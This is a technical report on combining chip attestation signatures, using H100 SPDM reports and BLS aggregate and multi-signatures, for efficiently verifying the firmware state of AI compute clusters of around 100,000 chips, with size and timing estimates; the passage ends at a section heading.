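# Aggregate signatures and multi-signatures for compact attestation of thousands of devices

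## What an attestation report contains and what it costs to check thousands

To make an ordinary digital signature, a signer uses a secret key to compute a short string from a message. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the string fits the message. Ten thousand signers produce ten thousand strings. An aggregate signature replaces them with a single short string whose length does not grow with the number of signers, although the verifier still has to know who signed. The signers may have signed different messages. If they all signed the same one, cryptographers call the result a multi-signature.

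Recent AI chips can produce an attestation report, a signed statement of the chip's configuration and the firmware (the low-level software built into a device) it is running. The party that checks the report, such as a regulator, an auditor or a customer renting the hardware, is called the verifier. Without a report, the verifier has to trust the owner's word that nobody has loaded old firmware with a known vulnerability or switched off a security setting. The report does not identify the program that the chip then runs.

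A verifier of a large AI cluster has to check one attestation report per chip. Whether combining the signatures helps depends on what else the reports contain and how long they take to check.

### One report, step by step

One example is the H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from the chip designer NVIDIA. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed its attestation process from scattered NVIDIA material and from experiments on the kernel module, the one open-source component. Some of the inner workings remain unclear. For example, NVIDIA's patents and an NVIDIA presentation differ on which of the chip's security processors produces the report, but this doesn't affect what the verifier receives.

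At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. When the GPU starts up, unchangeable boot code loads and authenticates the next layer of firmware, measures certain hardware fuses and derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the result. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so the key that signs each report traces back to one that NVIDIA certified.

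The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random value. An operator who has downgraded the firmware cannot answer with a report saved before the downgrade, because that report contains the wrong nonce. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* describes the software structure that holds a report, in which the nonce takes 32 bytes.

The GPU returns a message in the format of SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for querying hardware components about their identity and state. NVIDIA uses the SPDM 1.1 measurement response, unmodified, as the attestation report. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings, which is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if the input changes at all. Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in an H100 report, a block of metadata that identifies the driver and firmware versions, and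 the signature.

NVIDIA lists SHA-384 as the hash algorithm and ECDSA P-384 as the signature algorithm for the attesting parts of its GB200 switch systems, and NVIDIA (2025) gives the same pair for its network devices. The estimates below assume that the GPU uses them too. A SHA-384 hash is 384 bits, or 48 bytes. ECDSA is the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, and P-384 is the standard curve it uses here. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, which take 48 bytes each on P-384, for a total of 96 bytes.

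Most of the verifier's work is checking certificates. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates above them. The verifier checks each certificate's signature against the key in the certificate above it. Because the root is self-signed, the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a chain it had made itself. The verifier also queries an NVIDIA server, over the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

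After validating the certificate chain, the verifier uses the public key in the attestation certificate to check the report's signature, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of expected measurements, called reference integrity manifests, for each version of the driver and of the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier reads the version numbers from the report, fetches the two matching manifests, checks their signatures and certificate chains, and compares their hashes with those in the report, record by record. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

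NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the outcome in separate entries for the nonce, the certificate chain, revocation, the report's signature, the match with reference values, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. A verifier can run the checks itself or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, a cloud service that returns a signed result.

The verifier picks the manifest by the version that the GPU reports, so a GPU running genuine but outdated firmware can pass every check. Its signature is valid, and its hashes match the manifest for the old version. The verifier will miss this unless it has its own rule about which versions it accepts or NVIDIA has already revoked the certificate behind the old manifest.

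### The same procedure for 100,000 chips

A cluster of 100,000 such chips is realistic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier AI developer uses for training. In an example cluster of this size, 99,890 chips are healthy and run the current firmware, 100 run one of two outdated versions, and 10 are silent. The silent chips may have broken down, or someone may have unplugged them or deliberately kept them from answering.

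A verifier who follows the steps above receives 99,990 attestation reports, all with valid signatures. Applying the version rule to these reports identifies the 100 outdated chips and which of the two versions each one runs. The verifier can detect the 10 silent chips only with an existing list of the chips that should answer. Any compact substitute for the reports has to be judged against this result, which is complete and assigns every fault to a particular chip.

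The cluster is simpler than a real one, which also contains processors, switches and management controllers that produce their own reports. NVIDIA lists five kinds of attesting component on a GB200 switch tray alone.

### How many bytes, and where they are

NVIDIA's programming documentation allows up to 8,192 bytes for a GPU's attestation report and, in *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate*, up to 5,120 bytes for the attestation certificate chain. These are buffer sizes, so the actual contents may be much shorter. A rough minimum for the report is 3,200 bytes, assuming each of its 64 records holds a full SHA-384 hash. The hashes take up 3,072 bytes, and the nonce and signature take up the other 128.

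| Part of the evidence | Bytes per chip | For 99,990 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the report | 96 | 9.6 MB |
| Measurement hashes | 3,072 | 307 MB |
| Whole report, with hashes and signature | 3,200 to 8,192 | 320 to 819 MB |
| Certificate chain | up to 5,120 | up to 512 MB |
| Report and chain together | up to 13,312 | up to 1.33 GB |

Encoding a report for transport can make it larger. For its remote service, NVIDIA expects the SPDM request and response in base-64, a text encoding that makes binary data a third longer.

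The report signatures make up less than one per cent of the 1.33 GB. Each of the five certificates also carries a signature, and if those are about as long, all six together make up only about four per cent. A scheme that merged the 99,990 report signatures into one and changed nothing else would save only 9.6 MB, and the verifier would still have to download more than a gigabyte.

The large savings come from leaving out certificate chains and repeated measurements. If the verifier registers every chip's public key in advance, the chips don't have to send their certificate chains in each round of reporting, which saves up to 512 MB per round. Each P-384 key takes 96 bytes in the usual uncompressed form, so the register takes up about 10 MB, and the verifier downloads it only once. Many of the measurements are also identical. In the simplest case, the 99,990 responding chips have only three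 sets of hashes among them, one for the current firmware and one for each of the two old versions. Three full-length reports fit in 25 kB.

That simplest case is somewhat optimistic. NVIDIA has a repair procedure for certain Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) that permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses. The repair changes the chip's measurements, so two sound chips with identical firmware can report different hashes. A few extra variants would barely reduce the saving, but thousands would reduce it noticeably.

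If both savings are fully achieved, however, 9.6 MB of signatures and some kilobytes of other data remain. Combining the signatures becomes worthwhile only then, because they make up nearly all of the evidence. ECDSA signatures can't be merged by simple addition, so most of the literature on combining signatures turns to BLS signatures, which anyone can add together.

### How long it takes to check them one by one

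The provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver and should be common to large numbers of chips, so the verifier can check each one once and reuse the result. It can do the same with the manifests, since three firmware versions need only a handful. Each chip still has its own signatures on the report, the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate, which makes 299,970 checks for the cluster's 99,990 chips.

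If one processor core takes a millisecond for each P-384 check, the report signatures take 100 seconds and the certificates another 200, so one core finishes in five minutes. A server with 64 cores needs about five seconds. The millisecond is an assumed round number, not a benchmark result, but it should be a slow estimate for well-optimised software on a current server. Even if each check took ten milliseconds, the server would finish in under a minute.

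Checking for revoked certificates may well take longer than the signature arithmetic. With two certificates per chip to look up, the verifier sends about 200,000 queries to NVIDIA's server, and at a thousand answers a second it waits more than three minutes. Merging the chips' signatures would not shorten this wait. Registering keys in advance would, because the verifier could do the lookups at registration and repeat them on its own schedule, but it would then learn about a revocation later.

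A well-equipped verifier can receive all of this data over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about a second and check the signatures on one ordinary server within a few minutes. For a single regulator with a decent connection and a willing operator, collecting every report and checking every signature is the obvious choice, and it also yields the most information.

### Who would still want something smaller

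Over a slow connection of one megabit a second, 1.33 GB takes about three hours to send. With registered keys and shared measurements, the 9.6 MB of separate signatures takes 77 seconds. Most of the saving therefore comes before any signatures are combined, so a verifier with a slow connection has a strong reason to want a compact format and a weaker one to want aggregate signatures. The case for aggregation is stronger if the verifier wants fresh reports every few minutes.

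The total work also grows in proportion to the number of verifiers. If a thousand customers, insurers and foreign inspectors each want to check the cluster without trusting one another, each round they download up to 1.33 TB in total and use about 83 core-hours. The cluster's operator has to serve all those downloads. A short object that anyone can check reduces the work for both the operator and the verifiers.

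A public record has to keep everything it receives. If a single cluster submits one full set of evidence a day, the record grows by up to 486 GB a year. Storing only the separate signatures would take 3.5 GB a year at the same rate, or 84 GB if the cluster reported every hour. An ordinary archive can hold that, but it is a lot for a public ledger that many parties store in full.

Some operators can handle the volume of reports but object to their contents. An attestation report with its certificates identifies one physical chip. NVIDIA tells users of its remote service that it collects the device's unique identity and certificates for as long as it needs them. The results in NVIDIA's list include the exact driver and VBIOS versions and, optionally, identifiers for the links between each GPU and the switches around it. A reader could use 99,990 such records to inventory the cluster, including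 the patch level of each chip and perhaps part of the wiring. An operator might accept an inspector's right to know that the cluster runs approved firmware but still refuse to hand over that much detail. A combined signature helps such an operator only if the verifier can accept it without seeing the underlying reports.

### What governance proposals ask for

Interest in attesting whole clusters comes largely from people who want to verify rules on AI development. O'Gara and colleagues want regulators or auditors to be able to establish which chips and network components took part in a training run, because a developer could otherwise report some of the hardware and conceal the rest. They also discuss two designs that would limit the size of clusters. In one, the chips in a fixed pod communicate at high speed only with each other. In the other, chips check each other's cryptographic identities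 and enforce an adjustable cap on how many may connect. Both designs must allow for replacing failed chips, which are inevitable in a large cluster, so the list of expected signers keeps changing. O'Gara and colleagues offer no method for combining the attestations of individual devices into one architecture for the cluster, and list this as an open research question.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a harder setting, where states check one another's use of thousands of chips over several months and some are determined to cheat. They propose six layers of verification. One uses security features on the chips, including attestation, while others use devices attached from outside or rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They think the on-chip layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they expect that states could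 get around it until there is substantial further research. The research problems they single out for this layer concern the trustworthiness of each chip and its software, not how to merge the reports of many chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility, comes closest to assessing whether current hardware is adequate. Ansari judges that the protected environments in today's GPUs suit verification tasks on a single GPU better than the attestation of a full training run, partly because confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several of them. That has begun to change, as NVIDIA's *User Guide* for its attestation software lists multi-GPU systems using the newer Blackwell chips among the supported configurations. Ansari's entries on attestation contain no procedure for combining reports.

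Existing products do not fill the gap because they send a separate report for each GPU. NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3* describes a request to the company's remote service as one nonce and a list of evidence items, each with its own certificate. The shared nonce is useful because signers can sign the same message only if they have received the same challenge, but the list grows with every chip. Kostal's (2026) *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, a draft standard for machines that pair an Intel processor with a confidential GPU, does produce a single result, but the verifier has to check the evidence from every component to produce it. The base version is deliberately designed so that the whole result fails if any component fails. That makes sense for a handful of parts in one machine, but under the same rule the cluster of 100,000 would fail because of its 110 outdated or unresponsive chips, and the result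 would not show that the other 99,890 had passed.

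## How BLS signatures are combined and checked

A BLS signature is a point on an elliptic curve, and anyone can add two such points to get a third. Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham published the scheme, which is named after their initials, in 2001. It has since become common in blockchains, where many participants vote on the same data. *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme's operations and lists implementations by Ethereum, Algorand and others. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

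### The pairing

Here, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points with a rule for adding them. For a positive whole number *a*, the multiple *aP* is the sum of *a* copies of the point *P*. A computer can calculate *aP* from *a* and *P* in a fraction of a millisecond, even when *a* is a 255-bit number, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover *a* from *P* and *aP* in any reasonable time. ECDSA also relies on this, with *a* as the secret key and *aP* as the public key.

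BLS uses two groups of points, G1 and G2, each with the same prime number r of points. After r additions the multiples of a point start again from zero, so multipliers behave like the hours on a clock with r hours. A pairing is a function e that takes a point P from G1 and a point Q from G2 and returns an element of a third group, whose elements multiply instead of adding. BLS depends on one property of this function:

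e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab)

The multipliers come out of the brackets as an exponent. It follows that a multiplier can move from one side to the other, because e(aP, Q) and e(P, aQ) both equal e(P, Q)^a. It also follows that a sum inside the pairing turns into a product outside it: e(P, aQ + bQ) = e(P, Q)^(a+b) = e(P, aQ) · e(P, bQ). (The pairing must not return 1 for every input, or every check would pass.)

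A verifier checks a BLS signature by using a pairing to confirm that two different points were multiplied by the same number, without learning the number.

### Signing and checking one message

A chip picks a random secret key sk between 1 and r − 1. It publishes pk = sk·P, where P is a fixed point in G1 that everyone uses. To sign a message m, the chip first turns it into a point H(m) in G2, a step known as hashing to the curve, and then multiplies that point by its secret key:

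σ = sk·H(m)

The verifier knows P, pk, m and σ, and accepts the signature if

e(P, σ) = e(pk, H(m))

For an honest signature, both sides of the verification equation equal e(P, H(m))^sk. A forger would have to compute sk·H(m) from P, sk·P and H(m) without knowing sk. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible, which is a variant of the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption.

A device needs no random number to sign with BLS, so the same key and message always give the same signature. With ECDSA, a device can leak its secret key if its random number generator repeats a value. BLS signing avoids that risk, although the secret key must still come from good randomness.

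The IETF draft requires two further checks. The first confirms that the signature lies in the right group of points. On most curves used in practice, the pairing is undefined outside that group, and the resulting behaviour may allow forgeries. Boneh and colleagues note that some existing implementations skip this check. The second rejects a public key of zero. A device with that key has a zero signature on every message, which adds nothing to a sum of signatures, so anyone could list the device as having signed any message.

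### Adding signatures together

An aggregator is a machine that combines signatures on their way to the verifier. It does this by adding the signature points, and it doesn't need a signing key. The points can be added in any order, and any of them can itself be a sum of earlier signatures.

In a toy example with r = 101, every point in G1 is a multiple of P, every point in G2 is a multiple of Q, and all multipliers are reduced modulo 101. Three chips sign the same message, which hashes to 45Q.

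| Chip | Secret key | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7P | 7 × 45 = 315, which leaves 12Q |
| B | 19 | 19P | 19 × 45 = 855, which leaves 47Q |
| C | 30 | 30P | 30 × 45 = 1,350, which leaves 37Q |
| Sum | 56 | 56P | 96Q |

The aggregator sends 96Q. The verifier adds the three public keys to get 56P and compares two pairings. If g = e(P, Q), the signature side is e(P, 96Q) = g^96. The key side is e(56P, 45Q) = g^2520, and 2,520 leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101, so the two sides are equal.

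Suppose that chip C runs outdated firmware and signs a different message, with hash 80Q. Its signature is 30 × 80 = 2,400, or 77Q, and the new sum is 12 + 47 + 77 = 136, or 35Q. A verifier who assumes that all three chips signed the current message still expects g^96, finds g^35 and rejects the aggregate. If the verifier knows what C signed, it computes e(26P, 45Q) · e(30P, 80Q) = g^59 · g^77 = g^136 = g^35 and accepts.

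The toy version is not secure, because anyone can read the secret 7 from the label 7P. A real curve point is a pair of large coordinates that don't reveal the multiplier.

Signers can also add together Schnorr signatures, which are close relatives of ECDSA signatures, but only if they cooperate while signing. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018), in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation*, point out that this takes a multi-round protocol, whereas anyone can combine BLS signatures long after the signers have gone offline. If a chip in a cluster using Schnorr signatures stopped responding between rounds, the others would generally have to start again, and among 100,000 chips this could happen often. With BLS, each chip sends one message and does nothing more. Bacho and Wagner (2024), in *Tightly Secure Non-Interactive BLS Multi-Signatures*, call such schemes non-interactive.

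### Aggregate signatures, multi-signatures and threshold signatures

For an aggregate signature, where the messages may differ, the verification equation follows from the properties of the pairing. The aggregate is σ = sk₁·H(m₁) + … + skₙ·H(mₙ). Pairing it with P turns the sum into a product of n terms, and in each term the secret multiplier moves across to P, where it produces a public key:

e(P, σ) = e(pk₁, H(m₁)) · … · e(pkₙ, H(mₙ))

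With n distinct messages, the verifier computes n + 1 pairings, n on the right and one on the left. Checking the signatures separately would take 2n, so aggregation saves about half the pairings. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) counts the multiplications that join the terms as a further n operations. These take little computation compared with the pairings.

In a multi-signature, where the message is common, all the terms on the right contain the same point H(m), and the rule for sums works in reverse, gathering the keys into one:

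e(P, σ) = e(pk₁ + … + pkₙ, H(m))

The verifier now needs two pairings, whether there are three signers or 100,000. Only the work of adding up the signers' public keys still grows in proportion to their number. The verifier can do most of that in advance, because the sum doesn't depend on the message. The sum of the public keys of all devices on the list is the aggregate public key.

This shortcut is safe only if every key was generated honestly. *One For All* describes the unprotected scheme as naive and insecure, because an attacker can register a rogue key computed from an honest chip's key. The IETF draft describes three defences.

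Most real clusters fall between the two extremes. The draft's general procedure groups the signers by message, adds the public keys within each group and computes one pairing per group, plus one for the signature. In the example cluster, 99,890 chips sign a message naming the current firmware, and 100 chips sign one of two messages naming an old version, so the three messages require four pairings. The verifier must know which chips belong to which group and leave out the 10 that did not sign. To compute the largest group's key, it can subtract the keys of the 110 exceptions from the stored aggregate public key instead of adding 99,890 keys.

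In a threshold signature scheme, unlike in aggregate signatures and multi-signatures, the devices hold shares of a single secret key, and any large enough quorum can produce a signature under the one matching public key. In the toy group, suppose a dealer splits the secret key 7 into the shares 12, 17 and 22, which lie on a straight line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret: 2 × 12 − 17 = 7, and also 3 × 17 − 2 × 22 = 7. The three chips multiply 45Q by their shares and get 35Q, 58Q and 81Q. The first two chips combine their results as 2 × 35 − 58 = 12, and the last two as 3 × 58 − 2 × 81 = 12. Both pairs get 12Q, the ordinary signature under the secret key 7.

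The verifier of a threshold signature learns that enough holders of key shares signed, but not which ones. That may be ideal for company directors approving a payment, but it's a poor fit for attestation, because a chip that never answers goes unnoticed as long as the quorum is met. Someone also has to distribute the shares, or the chips have to create them jointly, before any signing can start. For blockchain votes, Lie and Marsh (2026), in *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains*, require that anyone can combine votes which the voters broadcast independently, and they state that threshold signing alone doesn't meet this requirement.

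### Sizes, and which group should hold the keys

Most recent BLS software uses the BLS12-381 curve. The "BLS" in the curve's name stands for Barreto, Lynn and Scott, who designed this family of curves; only Lynn is also a namesake of the signature scheme. A compressed point takes 48 bytes in G1 and 96 bytes in G2. Since the pairing takes one point from each group, an implementer can put the public keys in G1 and the signatures in G2, or the other way round.

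The IETF draft recommends the shorter public keys when signatures will be aggregated, because aggregation leaves only one signature but the number of keys stays the same. For 100,000 chips, short keys take up 4.8 MB and the aggregate signature is 96 bytes. With short signatures instead, the keys take up 9.6 MB and the aggregate signature is 48 bytes.

Small keys are also faster to add. *Releasing Constantine v0.2.0 (Jan 2025), a modular cryptography stack for Ethereum* (2024) includes timings of blst, a widely used BLS library, on a laptop processor from 2023. An addition takes 0.56 microseconds in G1 and 1.4 in G2, so summing 100,000 keys takes 0.056 seconds if the keys are in G1 and 0.14 if they are in G2. However, putting the keys in G1 means the chips have to sign in G2, which is slower. Multiplying a point by a secret key takes 97 microseconds in G1 and 216 in G2.

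Pelissier, in *What Are BLS Signatures and How Do They Work?*, recommends the opposite arrangement for systems that keep only the aggregate public key but must store every signature. An archive of separate reports from a cluster with fixed membership would be an example, but clusters replace failed chips, and the verifier needs the individual keys to account for chips that did not sign.

With keys in G1, the combined signature is 96 bytes, the same size as a single ECDSA signature on P-384. It replaces the 9.6 MB of separate signatures from the example cluster. The verifier must still receive or reconstruct every message, because it has to compute H(m) for each one to check the equation.

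Moving from P-384 to BLS12-381 also lowers the security margin. P-384 is designed for about 192 bits of security, meaning the best known attack takes around 2^192 steps, while BLS12-381 has 126 bits according to the IETF draft. This is probably acceptable for most verifiers, because 2^126 steps is also infeasible and a large quantum computer would break both curves.

The proven security of BLS is somewhat lower than its nominal level. Bacho and Wagner explain that the standard proof loses strength in proportion to the number of signatures an attacker has seen. After 2^30 signatures, an underlying problem of 128-bit difficulty guarantees only 98 bits for BLS. A chip that reports every hour for five years makes about 44,000 signatures, so it would lose around 15 bits. This is a limit of the proof and not a known attack, but Bacho and Wagner note that no proof of the current type can avoid the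 loss for ordinary BLS. Their remedy gives each signer two keys, and which one it uses depends on the message. These signatures still combine with ordinary BLS signatures, but the scheme adds one bit per signer, or 12.5 kB for 100,000 chips. The verifier can't fully compute the sum of the keys in advance, because it doesn't yet know which key each chip will use.

### What checking costs

The IETF draft gives times for a typical laptop at a security level of about 128 bits. Verifying a signature takes 79 microseconds with ECDSA and 2,700 with BLS, which is 34 times as long. Since a BLS verification consists mainly of two pairings, each pairing takes roughly 1,350 microseconds.

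These figures from the July 2026 version also appear in IETF's *BLS-signature* (2025), the November 2025 version, so they aren't new measurements. Current libraries are considerably faster. The blst library verifies a BLS signature in 825 microseconds on the laptop processor mentioned above, and Constantine, a competing library, takes 667. Sie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticating IoT Data on Ethereum after Pectra and Fusaka*, measured 1,771 microseconds with a third library on one core of a server.

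ECDSA has become faster too. *p256-ecdsa-verify/aws-lc-rs*, an undated benchmark of Amazon's cryptographic library, shows 38 microseconds per check on P-256, the curve that matches the draft's security level, compared with 72 to 87 on Sie and colleagues' server. However, the H100 appears to sign on P-384, which is slower. *p384-ecdsa-verify/aws-lc-rs*, from the same series of benchmarks, shows 147 microseconds, still well below the millisecond assumed earlier for a P-384 check. At that speed, one core would complete the 299,970 signature checks for the example cluster and its certificates in 44 seconds instead of five minutes.

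For 100,000 signers and a single core, the times are as follows.

| What the verifier checks | Pairings | IETF draft's timings | Library benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signatures one by one, P-256 | 0 | 7.9 s | 3.8 s |
| ECDSA signatures one by one, P-384 | 0 | not given | 15 s |
| BLS signatures one by one | 200,000 | 270 s | 82 s |
| One BLS aggregate, all messages distinct | 100,001 | 135 s | about 39 s |
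| One BLS multi-signature, common message | 2 | 0.003 s plus key additions | 0.06 s including key additions |

The benchmark column combines results from different machines, so small differences in it mean little. The BLS entries use blst. No one appears to have timed an aggregate of 100,000 distinct messages, so the 39 seconds is extrapolated from a batch of 180 messages by 180 signers, which took 69 milliseconds. That test measured batch verification, in which the verifier checks many separate signatures in one computation and multiplies each by a random number so that errors can't cancel each other out. A plain aggregate doesn't need the random multipliers and should be slightly faster.

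The extrapolated time is much lower than the number of pairings multiplied by the time for one, because pairings that are multiplied together share a slow final step. In Constantine's benchmarks, a check with one pair of points takes 498 microseconds and a check with eight takes 1,843 microseconds, so each further pair adds only about 190 microseconds. The draft-based estimate of 135 seconds counts the full time of a separate pairing for every pairing.

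When the messages are distinct, a BLS aggregate takes about ten times as long to check as the same number of P-256 ECDSA signatures, and two to three times as long as P-384 signatures. Adding cores doesn't change the ranking, because ECDSA checks can be split across cores just as easily.

Better pairing code alone wouldn't close the gap either, because the verifier also has to hash every distinct message to the curve. In G2, this takes blst 147 microseconds per message, as long as an entire P-384 verification. An experiment by Sie and colleagues comes close to isolating the hashing time. They checked 1,000 distinct messages from only ten devices, with the signatures in the faster group G1, and added up the hashes for each device so that only 11 pairings were needed. Checking still took 256 microseconds per message, against 72 for ECDSA on P-256, and they attribute the difference to hashing.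 They conclude that BLS aggregation isn't worthwhile for device records on Ethereum, where BLS was also the most expensive to check.

An aggregate BLS signature over distinct messages saves space but is slow to verify. It could still suit a public archive that pays for storage and expects few readers.

### Why a common message changes the result

When all signers sign the same message, the verifier hashes it once and computes two pairings, plus one point addition for each extra signer. In the blst benchmark, checking one message signed by 128 keys takes 877 microseconds, 52 more than checking a single signature. For 100,000 signers, the check takes 0.06 seconds, nearly all of it spent on point additions, but is still about 250 times faster than checking P-384 signatures one by one.

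The speed advantage of BLS starts with small groups. *Fastcrypto* (Chalkias, Lindstrøm and colleagues, 2024) compared BLS multi-signatures with EdDSA, a fast modern alternative to ECDSA that has its own batch mode, and found that BLS was quicker from about 40 to 45 signatures upwards. For the blockchain Sui, which had 106 validators at the time, BLS took half as long as EdDSA. According to the benchmark figures, BLS breaks even with P-384 at only six signatures.

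The 0.06-second figure applies only if the verifier keeps the public keys in memory, uncompressed and ready for addition, which takes 9.6 MB. A compressed key stores only one of the point's two coordinates, so the verifier has to calculate the other. In Constantine's benchmarks, that takes 11 microseconds per key, or 45 with all the validity checks. Reloading and rechecking the whole list every time would take 4.5 seconds and lose most of the gain over ECDSA. The IETF draft allows a verifier to remember which keys it has already validated, so it can do this work once, at registration.

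A verifier that also stores the aggregate public key is even faster. For the example cluster, it subtracts 110 keys, adds the 100 keys of the outdated chips in two groups, hashes three messages and computes four pairings. This takes less than two milliseconds on the laptop processor.

How much the saving matters depends on the verifier. A server with 64 cores can check 100,000 P-384 signatures in about a quarter of a second, so the difference would hardly be noticeable there, but it would be on a small device. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, an inexpensive computer, Sie and colleagues measured 0.8 milliseconds per P-256 check, so checking the cluster's 100,000 signatures would take 80 seconds, or perhaps five minutes with P-384. The operations they timed were 11 to 16 times slower on this board than on the server. If point additions slow down by a similar factor, the board could check the multi-signature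 in a second or two.

Some of the extra computation falls on the chips. BLS signing took 0.40 milliseconds on the server, against 0.026 for P-256, and 5.7 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. A chip that reports every few minutes has ample time for that. Hardware support is a harder obstacle. According to Sie and colleagues, the secure elements in today's devices support P-256 but not BLS, so a chip designer would have to add it.

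A common message also has to be identical down to the last bit. If every report contains the chip's serial number, or a nonce sent to that chip alone, the chips sign 100,000 different messages even when all the firmware is the same, and the check takes 39 seconds instead of 0.06. To improve efficiency, Ethereum's developers used the 2025 Pectra upgrade, as *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* notes, to remove an index from the data that validators sign. The index had differed between committees of validators, so validators who agreed about everything else had still been signing different messages.

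## Getting thousands of chips to sign the same message

In today's formats, no two chips produce identical attestation reports, even if they are the same model and run the same firmware with the same settings. The fast check therefore requires a second kind of message that contains only what all healthy chips have in common, and the designer has to put the remaining information elsewhere.

### Which fields can be common

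The *SPDM Specification* (2025), maintained by the industry group DMTF, sets out what a device signs when it reports its measurements. The signature covers a transcript of the whole exchange: the messages in which the two sides agreed on a protocol version and algorithms, the verifier's request, and the device's response. Some details may differ on NVIDIA's GPUs, which use the older version 1.1. Google Cloud also cites that version as the format of raw GPU reports.

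| What the device signs | Same for all healthy chips? | In a common message |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce, 32 bytes | Yes, if the verifier sends every chip the same one | Keep, as the nonce for the round |
| Device's own nonce, 32 bytes | No | Leave out |
| Context, 8 bytes that the device copies from the request | Yes | Keep, for example to identify the policy |
| Negotiated version, capabilities and algorithms | Usually | Replace with a fixed label |
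| Firmware hashes and version numbers | Only within one firmware version | Replace with the hash of an approved list |
| Hardware configuration | Not always | Move to a separate record |
| Debug mode and its history | Current mode yes, history no | Require debugging to be off, and move the history to a separate record |
| Manufacturer's own data, up to 1,024 bytes | Depends on the manufacturer | Leave out or move to a separate record |

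The device's own nonce is enough to make every message different, even if the verifier sends every chip the same challenge. Under the 2025 standard, each response must contain 32 bytes that the device should choose at random. The verifier's nonce already prevents replays, so a new format could omit the device's nonce, but this would require changing the standard or adding a separate signing command to the chip's firmware.

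The serial number is easier to remove because it is usually in the device's certificate, where DMTF recommends a text field with the manufacturer, product and serial number. A verifier that has registered the keys in advance can look up the serial number from the key. The standard already lets the verifier indicate in a request that it knows the device's public key.

Even the measurements can differ between healthy chips with identical firmware. One debug flag in the standard records whether anyone has used invasive debugging on a particular chip since it left manufacturing. The Hopper memory repair described earlier has a similar effect. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the repair as legitimate, so a repaired GPU fails attestation although nothing is wrong with it. Healthy chips would also fail if an approved list didn't account for the repair.

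NVIDIA already omits instance-specific measurements from its reference lists for the security controllers in its servers. It also uses one reference entry for both switches on a tray, because it expects them to run the same firmware except for short periods when only one has been updated. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, such a period could last hours or days, during which the verifier would have to approve both versions or accept a long list of exceptions.

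### One nonce for the whole round

A shared nonce protects against replays as well as separate nonces do, as long as it is unpredictable. One chip can't pass off another chip's signature as its own, because their keys differ.

When there are several verifiers, each has to be sure that nobody told the operator the nonce in advance. If a thousand verifiers each sent their own nonce, every chip would have to sign a thousand times per round. The operator can avoid this by combining the verifiers' random values in a hash tree, hashing the values in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. The root serves as the nonce for the round. Each verifier receives the ten hashes that connect its own value to the root, which take 480 bytes with SHA-384. The operator could not have known the root before receiving that verifier's value, so one round of signing can convince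 all thousand verifiers.

The nonce gives only the earliest time a chip could have signed. The latest is when the verifier receives the result, so a slow round gives an operator more time to change the firmware before or after a chip signs.

The common message also needs a label for its purpose and an identifier for the policy. SPDM signatures already carry a label, "measurements signing" or "challenge_auth signing", so that a signature made for one purpose can't be accepted for the other. The policy identifier would likewise prevent a signature made for one approved list, or one version of a list, from being accepted for another.

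### Where the individual details go

The simplest place for chip-specific details is a separate record. Each chip uses its ordinary ECDSA key to sign its serial number, repair state and debug history, together with the nonce for the round. The operator stores these records, and the verifier asks for a random sample. If one per cent of the chips have a suspicious record, a sample of 500 has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips do, the chance falls to about 39 per cent.

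With separate records, an operator can change a chip's settings after the round, send the chip the old nonce again, and obtain a newer record that appears to belong to that round. A commitment to the records prevents this if the verifier receives it during the round. To make the commitment, the operator collects every chip's record and builds a hash tree from them. The operator then sends each chip the root and the hashes that connect the chip's record to the root. For 100,000 records, each chip needs 17 of these hashes, or 816 bytes. Each chip checks that the tree contains its record and then signs a common message that includes the root.

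The verifier can later ask for any record and check it against the root, so the chips don't need to sign their records separately. However, this method requires a second round of communication with every chip. If a chip fails between the two rounds, the verifier can treat it as silent, and the others don't have to start again as they would in the Schnorr protocols.

### From SEDA to the default message

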